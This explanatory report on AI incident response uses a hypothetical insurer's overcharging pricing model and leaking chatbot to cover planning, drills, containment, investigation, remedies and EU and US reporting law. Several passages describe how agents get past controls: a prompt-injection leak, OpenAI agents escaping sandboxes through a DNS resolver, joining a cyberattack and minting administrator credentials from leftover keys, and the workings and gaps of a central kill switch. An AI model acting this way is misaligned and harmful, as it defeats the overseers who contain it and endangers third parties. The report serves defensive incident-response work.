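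An analyst who reports that the pricing model is unfair is also criticising the head of pricing. Microsoft advises making escalation "psychologically safe", because a needless alarm does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. This is sensible, but an analyst who fears losing a promotion also needs formal protection. The plan should let people report anonymously and bypass the system owner, for instance by going to the compliance department. It should also promise in writing that nobody will suffer for reporting in good faith, and that reporters will learn the outcome. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires most companies with 50 or more workers to have a confidential channel, and it forbids retaliation. But it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, so the insurer's own promise should extend to reports that turn out to involve no breach.

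### What suppliers owe

The insurer's chatbot involves four organisations. An AI developer trained the model, a cloud platform runs it, a software firm built the chatbot around it, and the insurer uses it. Suppose the leak happened because a stranger typed instructions that tricked the chatbot into fetching other people's records, an attack known as prompt injection. CoSAI works through almost the same case and gives each party something different to answer for:

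- The model developer answers for how easily the model falls for such tricks, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The software firm answers for filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the records.
- The insurer, as deployer, answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a response procedure.

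The division lets all four start on their own repairs during an incident without first agreeing on who was at fault. CoSAI's principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, but it makes an exception for the most autonomous agents, where the agent platform's supplier and the application developer share accountability. The insurer should still name one company to call first.

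CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts. Besides the basic terms on model versions and emergency contact, the insurer's contract should promise:

- notice of incidents at other customers that use the same version, soon enough for the insurer to meet its own legal deadlines;
- preservation of the provider's logs on request, before routine deletion;
- test results for each new version, including tests for bias;
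- equivalent promises from the provider's own suppliers;
- permission to share findings with regulators and affected customers;
- attendance at an exercise once a year;
- a rule on who pays for refunds.

A contract cannot hide an AI incident from customers. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the airline's bereavement policy in 2022, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay the customer $812.02.

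### The CoSAI and Microsoft guidance compared

CoSAI and Microsoft both build on ordinary security response. CoSAI's incident framework adds a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and a list of what to log, such as the full prompt and answer, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. It also matches containment to the type of system: staff reset the memory of a chatbot that remembers past conversations, quarantine the documents of one that looks things up, and disable the tools of an agent. It includes six sample playbooks in a format that security software can read.

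Microsoft's approach to AI incidents also covers harms outside the traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as dangerous instructions or content that targets particular groups. Under its three-stage timetable, responders reduce the harm within an hour, extend the blocks to related cases within 24 hours, and repair the source over the following days or weeks. They keep monitoring after each stage instead of relying on a single test. Microsoft also recommends rotation and breaks for staff who have to look at disturbing material. It acknowledges that triage is slower while people learn the new categories, and that fewer staff are available when some are resting.

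The biggest difference is in scope. CoSAI's summary counts bias and declining accuracy as incidents and calls for playbooks on both. Yet a note at the end excludes fairness, hallucinations and content safety from the project, and all six sample playbooks concern attacks. They would help the insurer with its leaking chatbot but hardly at all with its overcharging model. Microsoft tells organisations to watch for unexpected behaviour after an update, which is what began on 2 March. But most of its emergency measures, such as content filters and blocked inputs, suit a chatbot better than a pricing model.

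CoSAI and Microsoft also differ on what to do first. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends that responders stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. Microsoft's order is better for the insurer because more records may leak while responders make copies. If the logs are already going to a separate store, as they should be, the conflict mostly disappears.

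Both sets of guidance are based on professional experience rather than comparisons between organisations, and they are not fully independent because one of the CoSAI framework's editors works at Microsoft.

### One plan or two

An organisation with a security incident plan can extend it to AI or write a second one. Japan AISI and Meghnagi and colleagues favour extending it, because the security team already has people on call, a contact list and some practice. Japan AISI adds that many AI incidents first look like security incidents, so staff with two plans would have to diagnose the problem before they knew which one to use. Meghnagi and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Deloitte in Italy, propose a 90-day schedule for the extension. The organisation would add new incident categories and check its logs in the first month, write containment playbooks in the second and run an exercise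 in the third. Like Sure's timetable, this schedule leaves the means of stopping a system until late.

A separate plan is useful because security teams look for attackers, and many AI incidents have none. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not involve an attacker. The share may be lower today, since that sample predates ChatGPT and leaves out attacks that victims kept quiet. But the overcharging at the insurer had no attacker either, and a security analyst might close such a case after finding no intrusion. NIST is planning two sets of guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one for attacks on AI and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second may cover only matters such as national security and public safety, in which case neither would cover an unfair insurance premium.

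The insurer should extend its security plan. The plan should have one telephone number, one list of leads and one severity scale, with an AI annex covering the extra triggers, the kinds of harm and the playbooks. When there is no attacker, someone from outside the security team should be able to lead the response. A separate plan makes more sense for a company with no security plan worth extending, or one whose chatbot serves millions of people and whose incidents mostly concern what the chatbot tells them. Such a company needs a rule for unclear cases. San José's rule is to contact the AI lead, the head of information security and the lawyers.

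### Running an exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan work through an invented incident. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector just as officials are relying on it to judge a politically explosive video. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more than 50 experts four hours for its first AI exercise, which simulated a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. The insurer could rehearse the chatbot leak in an afternoon:

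1. The organiser writes a timeline of the leak and its cause, which the players do not see. The players include someone from the provider.
2. A call handler receives an email from an invented customer who saw a stranger's diagnosis in the chat. The clock starts.
3. The players look up the real inventory entry, telephone numbers and contract, and they ring the numbers. If nobody answers, they have to manage without that person.
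4. The organiser adds trouble. The incident lead is on a plane, and a journalist has a screenshot.
5. When somebody decides to stop the chatbot, an engineer actually does it on a test copy.
6. Engineers search a set of artificial logs for affected customers, and the organiser compares their list with the names planted there.
7. The group reviews the results the same day and gives each gap an owner and a deadline.

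The exercise should measure how long it takes to notice the harm, to decide on a stop, to carry it out, and to find the people affected. Microsoft's benchmark is that at least one containment action should be possible within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. A team can meet this benchmark and still take hours to declare the incident, so the insurer should time the decision separately.

In the April incident, the insurer took 42 days to notice the problem but less than three hours to stop the model. An exercise that begins with a telephone call tests only what happens after someone has noticed. To test detection as well, the organiser can take a month of quotes, hide an 18% overcharge for recent arrivals in them, and run them through a copy of the monitoring system. The insurer's old alarm would have missed the overcharge.

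CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises every quarter, while Microsoft and the San José template call for at least one a year. The insurer could realistically run one full exercise a year, plus a half-hour drill in stopping the model whenever the provider changes the version or a new person takes over the authority to switch it off.

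## Detecting, containing and investigating an incident

The insurer switched off its overcharging model less than three hours after the broker's call on 13 April, but took another eleven weeks to close the incident. Engineers still had to find the cause and restore a working model, and the company owed refunds to people who did not know they had overpaid.

| Date | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
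| Mon 2 March | Harm begins | The provider installs the new version |
| Mon 13 April, 9:10 | Detection | A broker reports different prices for two similar clients |
| 9:25 | Triage | The incident lead provisionally rates the event serious |
| 9:40 | Evidence | An engineer copies the logs and notes the model version |
| 10:45 | Triage | The logs show an 18% gap for about 420 recent arrivals |
| 11:50 | Containment | The head of pricing switches the model off, and staff use the old rate table |
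| Tue 14 to Wed 15 April | Diagnosis | Engineers trace the gap to missing medical records and find 60 more victims |
| Mon 20 April | Return to service | The February version takes over from manual quoting |
| Mon 27 April | Remedy | Letters and refunds go out |
| Thu 7 May | Review | Staff and the provider agree on causes and corrective actions |
| Mon 8 June | Repair | A corrected version passes its tests and goes live |
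| Tue 30 June | Closure | The insurer has reached, or tried three times to reach, everyone on the list |
| Tue 1 September | Check | Someone outside the data team tests whether the new alarm works |

### Detection and triage

AI providers usually detect problems in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, and slower classifiers examine what the filters flag. Other programs periodically search the logs for failures that the real-time checks miss. The insurer's overcharge could only have been found by searching the logs, because each inflated quote looked plausible.

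A separate alarm for recent arrivals would have caught the overcharge, but it would also have raised false alarms. Suppose that prices for comparable applicants normally have a standard deviation of 20%. The insurer quotes about 14 recent arrivals a day, so their daily average typically varies by about 5% by chance. An alarm set at twice that, about 11%, would catch an 18% overcharge on the first day about nine times in ten. It would also go off by chance about six times a year. If the insurer watched 20 such groups, it would get more than 100 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop looking at them. Weekly averages are a better compromise here. They lower the threshold to about 5%, the insurer's own limit, and produce about one false alarm per group a year, but an overcharge could run for a week before the alarm went off.

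Triage starts by checking whether the report is true. Comparing the broker's two clients proved little, because the one with the higher quote might have had an illness the broker did not know about. The head of pricing therefore compared the stored inputs for both quotes and found that they differed only in a gap in one medical record. She then compared all recent arrivals since 2 March with similar applicants. Meanwhile, the incident lead searched the complaints queue for related cases and found two that call handlers had closed as ordinary complaints about prices.

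### Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services

The largest body of evidence on how incidents are detected and repaired in practice comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services, dating from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services. It is the source of the 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The researchers also read a smaller set of high-severity incidents by hand to study symptoms, causes and fixes.

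| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people, not monitors, detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft does not disclose the actual times, so the units are good only for comparison: the AI incidents took about 72% longer.

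The monitors left more incidents for people to find and raised more false alarms. Changing their thresholds would not have fixed both problems, because a more sensitive monitor misses fewer incidents but raises more false alarms. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers had adapted many of these monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor that counts failed requests will not detect a fluent wrong answer. But some of the difference probably arose because many of the AI services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview.

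Late detection by people also slowed the response. Another team had to take over 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that automated monitors reported. An automatic alert typically identifies the failing service, while customers can only describe what they saw on the screen. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner than those without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the guides, but engineers also tend to write guides for familiar problems, which would have been quicker to solve anyway.

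The study covers reliability much more than harm to people. Slow or failing services made up 49.8% of the high-severity AI incidents and failed deployments 35.7%. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, and about a quarter of those involved content filters that let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. A model that promptly returned an unfair price would probably not appear in these records. The percentages also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. All the data come from one company, where most of the researchers worked, and predate the wide use of AI agents.

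### Preserving evidence

Containment can destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and a rollback may overwrite the settings that caused the harm. The insurer's logs already went to a separate store, so the engineer needed only a few minutes to make a read-only copy and note the version number and settings. For the chatbot, the copy would also have to include its standing instructions.

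Sidhu and colleagues add the organisational context, which is easier to forget. An investigator needs to know who approved the March version, what test results they had seen and which safeguards were recorded as being in place. This information is often in emails and meeting notes, which some companies delete automatically after a few months. The insurer's lawyer therefore suspended deletion on the first afternoon and asked the provider in writing to do the same.

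Such evidence is also sensitive. The insurer let two named analysts open the medical histories and recorded what they looked at. Investigators who needed only prices and dates worked from a copy without names.

### Containment options compared

Responders can block the harmful inputs or users, restrict what the system can do, go back to an earlier version, or shut the system down.

| Option | Speed | Side effects | What it leaves unsolved |
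|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking inputs or users | Minutes, if a filter or blocklist exists | Turns away some legitimate requests | Attackers rephrase or open new accounts; no help if ordinary inputs cause the harm |
| Restricting features | Minutes to hours, if the feature has its own switch | Some users lose the function they rely on | Any fault in the rest of the system |
| Rollback | Minutes if the old version is still running, days if someone has to rebuild it | Loses recent improvements, including security fixes | Faults that both versions share; harm already done |
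| Full shutdown | Seconds to minutes | Everybody loses the service, which can be dangerous | The cause, and what to use in the meantime |

The first two options would have worked badly for the pricing model. To block the harmful inputs, the insurer would have had to refuse quotes to people with gaps in their records, leaving those it had overcharged with no insurance. Switching off the medical-history feature would have changed everyone's price in ways that nobody had tested. Rollback was the best fit, but the provider needed several days to make the February version available again. The head of pricing therefore chose to shut the model down completely and use the old rate table until the rollback.

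O'Brien and colleagues list many intermediate restrictions for companies that offer AI models over the internet. A provider can cap hourly requests, shorten the text a model can take into account, reset long conversations, stop customers from retraining the model for their own purposes, or limit access to approved customers. None of these restrictions work once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers.

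Restricting access to an approved list of customers can also fail. In one fictional case, attackers use a leaked model to get past a company's filters and extract instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but realises that the attackers could probably break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws its own model altogether.

A system becomes harder to shut down as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it. If a hospital or power company relies on a model, its provider has to weigh the harm of shutting the model down against the harm of leaving it running, preferably before an emergency.

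### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent on an information-search task in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into computers' numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) takes these details from the company's technical report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

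OpenAI had already been through a worse incident in July, when thousands of its agents got out of a sandbox and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and paused training for two weeks, then announced better controls on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were signs of trouble well before the discovery. It also reports that in a separate test, another model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders who stop an agent therefore also have to cancel every credential it could have accessed.

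OpenAI planned to end the September pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, rather than on a set date. Using conditions this way is good practice, although OpenAI itself judged whether they were met. The extent of the incident was less clear than its cause. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

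TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI has since described a central halt system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself.
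2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks the model to generate something, the server checks its permission and refuses.
4. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all such requests until it is working again.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because servers normally keep temporary copies of the permissions to avoid checking every request afresh. In that time, a thousand agents that each act every five seconds could take 7,000 more actions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

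Thirty-five seconds is still very short compared with the weeks that passed in July between the first warning signs and the discovery, but it covers only the time after someone or something has decided to stop the job. Control Room also cannot recall data an agent has already sent, and a script an agent had started on another computer would presumably keep running.

Refusing all requests when the control system fails makes sense for research, where it mostly wastes time. It would be a poor choice for a hospital's triage tool unless staff had another way to sort patients.

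### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

At Anthropic in 2025, investigators had to disentangle several causes at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September of that year, recounts that users began to complain in early August about worse answers from its AI model, Claude. The complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults:

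- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made matters worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse time than others.
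- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers with one type of chip. Claude then occasionally produced very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.
- **Faulty word selection.** Another change in late August exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers rolled back the change for one model on 4 September and for a second on 12 September. They also did so for a third, although they could not reproduce the bug there.

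Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These measures missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. If every misrouted request had failed outright, the first fault would initially have lowered a benchmark score by 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a typical score of 80%, chance alone often moves the result by more than that. The insurer's alarm on its overall average price had the same weakness.

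Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because the change was routine.

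### Finding the cause

Chen and colleagues found that the same symptom in an AI service could have several different causes. Gibberish from a model, for example, might come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a badly written request. Investigators therefore need methods for ruling out causes.

The quickest way to find the cause is to list everything that changed shortly before the harm began. The insurer had one obvious likely cause, the version of 2 March. Anthropic had three changes on overlapping schedules, and users who wrote in at different times were describing different faults.

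Investigators can next rerun stored cases, changing one thing at a time. On 14 April, engineers at the insurer and the provider ran the inputs from the 420 inflated quotes through the February version, and the price gap disappeared. This pointed to the new version but didn't explain what was wrong with it. They then reran the March version with the gaps in the medical records filled in, and the overcharge fell from 18% to under 1%. Finally, they deleted records from the files of healthy long-term residents, and those residents' prices rose. A suspected cause is much more convincing if investigators can both remove the fault and bring it back. With a chatbot, they would have to repeat each run many times because its answers vary.

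The test on long-term residents also showed that the list of victims was incomplete. Engineers searched the logs for everyone with missing records, not only recent arrivals, and found another 60 people whom the narrower search would have missed. Most of them had former doctors who had closed their practices.

Anthropic's compiler bug shows that a diagnosis can seem right and still be wrong. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. That bug's behaviour changed depending on what ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a single clean test would have been weak evidence of a fix.

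Tests of this kind find the technical cause. To find out why nobody prevented it, investigators commonly keep asking why. The March version overcharged people because it treated missing records as a sign of illness. The provider did not notice because nearly all its test records were complete, and the insurer did not notice because nobody there had the job of testing a new version before it went live. This method is weak because it follows a single chain of causes, and investigators tend to stop when they reach a person they can blame. The insurer's review had to ask separately why the harm lasted six weeks, and that question led it to the monitoring.

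Investigators need to search more widely for causes when an incident involves an AI agent, because agents act over many steps and on material that other people wrote. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools.

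In the insurer's chatbot leak, the system factor is the model's weak resistance to prompt injection. The contextual factors are the stranger's text and a search tool that could open any customer's file. The cognitive error is that the chatbot treated the stranger's text as an instruction. The insurer can do little about the model's training or its mistakes, but it can limit the search tool to the logged-in customer's file.

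Under the scheme, the open route through the DNS resolver in OpenAI's September incident was a contextual factor, and closing it would not explain why the agent looked for a way out. Axios reports that OpenAI attributed the July attack to the agents trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. An agent's written reasoning can offer clues to why it acted, but investigators should check it against what the agent did, since that reasoning does not always reflect what drove the behaviour.

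### Repair and return to service

Engineers can end the harm from an incident without removing its cause. In the Microsoft data, code bugs caused 21.5% of the high-severity AI incidents, but code changes accounted for only 7.6% of the fixes. Even if all of those changes fixed code bugs, engineers ended about two thirds of the incidents caused by bugs in some other way. New code has to be designed, tested and released, so people with a deadline look for something faster.

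Improvised measures were the most common fix, ending 22.4% of incidents. In one case, a malicious user had bypassed a limit on request size, so engineers blocked the user and then enforced the limit. Another 19.7% of incidents ended when the service recovered by itself, and rollback ended 15.2%. Infrastructure faults, such as failing chips, were the largest cause at 27.2%, followed by wrong or missing settings at 24.5%.

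This is a sensible way to work as long as someone later fixes the bug. The study does not report how often that happened. An incident record should therefore have separate fields for when the harm stopped and when the cause was removed. At the insurer, those dates were 13 April and 8 June.

The insurer brought the February version back on 20 April, after a week of manual quoting. Before the restart, engineers ran all 6,000 stored quotes through that version and looked for gaps above 5% in any group large enough to measure. For two days, it also calculated prices in the background while staff continued to quote from the rate table. The head of pricing and the incident lead then signed off on the restart. For the first month, staff checked prices by group every day and kept the rate table available.

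The insurer was right to treat the old version as suspect until it passed. After a shutdown everybody wants the service back, so people soon relax a vague standard. OpenAI took a similar approach to its own training during the September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). The guidelines include a part on investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal it is still working towards.

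### Remedy for the people harmed

Technical incident plans often end when the service is restored, but O'Brien and colleagues include remedies for customers in the recovery stage. For the insurer, providing those remedies took the longest.

Of the 480 people to whom the insurer had quoted too high a price, 300 had bought a policy. The insurer automatically refunded them with interest and lowered their premiums. The other 180 were harder to compensate because some had gone to a competitor and some had no insurance. The insurer sent them the correct price and offered to start their cover from the date of the original quote, so that an illness since then would not count as a pre-existing condition. Two people had paid hospital bills in the meantime and could now claim them. Many recipients had been in the country for less than two years, so the insurer sent the letters in several languages and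 telephoned those who did not reply.

A uniform remedy is enough when the loss is small and hard to trace. In spring 2026 Anthropic again investigated complaints about quality, in its coding tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company reset the usage limits of all subscribers, whether or not the faults had affected them. This remedy was quick, and nobody had to prove a loss. It would not have worked for the insurer, because a small discount for every customer would have given most of the money to people the insurer had not harmed.

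### Post-incident reviews and corrective actions

A post-incident review should take place within a few weeks, before people forget what they knew and when. The insurer held its review on 7 May. The head of risk led it, because the head of pricing had chosen the model and the data team had set the alarm. The written account covered:

- the timeline, including how long each step took;
- what staff knew at each point, so that readers do not judge them by what came out later;
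- the technical cause, the reasons nobody had prevented it and the reasons it lasted so long;
- what had worked, such as the rate table;
- corrective actions, and any risks the insurer had decided to accept.

The review named roles instead of individuals and did not consider discipline. Any misconduct should be handled in a separate process, because a call handler who expects a reprimand for closing an earlier complaint has a good reason not to mention it.

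Reviews most often become vague when they set out corrective actions. An action such as "improve monitoring" has no end point, so nobody can show that it failed. An action that someone can check later specifies the cause it addresses, the exact change, an owner, a deadline and a test of whether the change had the intended effect.

| Vague action | Action the insurer adopted | How someone will check it |
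|---|---|---|
| Improve price monitoring | From 1 June, the head of data runs a weekly alarm that goes off at a 5% gap for recent arrivals or for people with missing records | On 1 September, someone outside the data team hides an 18% overcharge in a copy of the week's quotes, and the alarm must go off |
| Test updates more carefully | From 1 June, no new version goes live until the head of pricing has signed a comparison of old and new prices, by group, on 5,000 stored quotes | An auditor lists every version installed since June and looks for a comparison signed before each launch |
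| Remind staff to report unfair prices | From 15 May, the head of customer service has call handlers ask whether the caller knows a similar person who pays less, and pass on every "yes" | Two test callers ring in August, and both reports must reach the AI incident contact within an hour |

The checks on the alarm and the call handlers test whether each change works. The check on updates would show only that people followed the procedure, so the auditor should also rerun one of the comparisons.

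Anthropic's 2025 postmortem contains both specific and vague actions. It reports that engineers had added tests for unexpected characters to the release process, which an outsider with access could verify in an afternoon. The company also promises to keep improving its evaluations and to build better debugging tools, but gives no date or measure. This is normal for a public document, and the company may well have kept a stricter list internally.

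The spring 2026 incident partly tested those actions. Anthropic had promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, but it again learned of the faults from users' complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and says the company could immediately confirm that the systems serving the model itself were unaffected. The new faults lay outside the serving systems that failed in 2025, so evaluations aimed at those systems could have worked as intended and still missed them. When the insurer reviews its pricing alarm in September, it should also check whether anyone is monitoring the claims model.

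## Reporting an incident to regulators, suppliers and the public

Once the pricing model was switched off, the insurer's lawyer had to work out whom the company was obliged to tell. That depends on the kind of system, the harm it caused, whether the company is the provider or the deployer, and when somebody there first knew. Laws written for AI incidents cover few systems, mainly those that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and the most capable general-purpose models. Older laws, such as data protection laws, apply whether or not AI was involved.

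### The main legal duties

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
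| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | In force; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
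| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models, to the state | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data, to the data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | In force |

A market surveillance authority is a national body that enforces product rules. For an insurer's pricing model it will usually be the financial supervisor.

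Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the number of days allowed is only the maximum.

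Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, adds that developers must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

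Regulators may want much more than the first report. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bastians and Herbosch consider the July incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The Act's definition requires harm, so if staff stop an escaped agent before it damages anything, the developer may have nothing it must report.

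California's law, SB 53, goes further by covering some incidents that cause no harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

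New York at first defined incidents by a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the act in December 2025. Neither state law would apply to the insurer, which only uses other companies' models.

### Postponed rules and unfinished guidance

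The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The delay also covers the deployer's duty to keep logs for six months.

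The reporting duty in Article 73 has nothing to apply to yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the regulation postpones the rules that define them. One could argue that the duty itself began in August 2026, since the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for the reporting duty too.

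Even after that, the rules may not cover some systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they cover it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The insurer's pricing model would be one of these older systems, and the insurer's lawyers and the regulator could argue at length over whether an update like the one of 2 March is a significant change.

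The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, with a draft reporting template, and Latvijas Banka still listed both as drafts after the July 2026 postponement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the vague and undefined terms that the guidance is meant to clarify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) addresses some of this criticism, but several of its lists of examples are unfinished and end in a bracketed ellipsis. A company can use the draft to prepare, but the details are likely to change. The Commission has already published a separate template for general-purpose models.

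### The insurer's clock

The insurer had no duty under Article 73 in April 2026. Suppose, though, that the article had applied in full.

The lawyer would first ask whether the overcharging was a serious incident. Nobody died and nothing was destroyed, so it could qualify only as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in the supply of services, and a surcharge that falls mostly on recent immigrants may well be indirect discrimination. In its draft, the Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", but it gives no number, so it is unclear whether 480 people are enough. The Commission gives a fairly similar example of a tool that infers hereditary conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises those customers' premiums. A cautious lawyer would report the overcharging, because the Act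 does not mention scale.

The 15 days run from when the insurer became aware of the incident, and that moment is hard to date. At 9:10 on 13 April it had one unverified complaint. At 10:45 it had logs showing an 18% gap, after which it could hardly deny knowing. An authority might even argue that the insurer knew when it received the first of two earlier complaints, both of which call handlers had closed.

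As the deployer, the insurer must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. It must then inform any importer or distributor, and the authority. The insurer contacted the provider before noon. Its message should have included the version number, a few example quotes, the number of people affected and when the model was switched off, because the provider has the main duty to report but cannot see the insurer's customers. If the provider had not answered within 24 hours, the provider's duties would have passed to the insurer.

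The provider knew of the problem by the afternoon of 13 April, so the latest it could report was 28 April. But engineers confirmed the link to the March version on 14 April, so the provider would have had to report immediately.

The report might have been due even sooner, by 15 April, if the provider had also supplied the March version to insurers in several other EU countries, because the incident could then have been a "widespread infringement". That classification is uncertain because the draft's examples of the collective interests at stake are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. Only the provider knows where else the version is running, which is a good reason to call the provider early.

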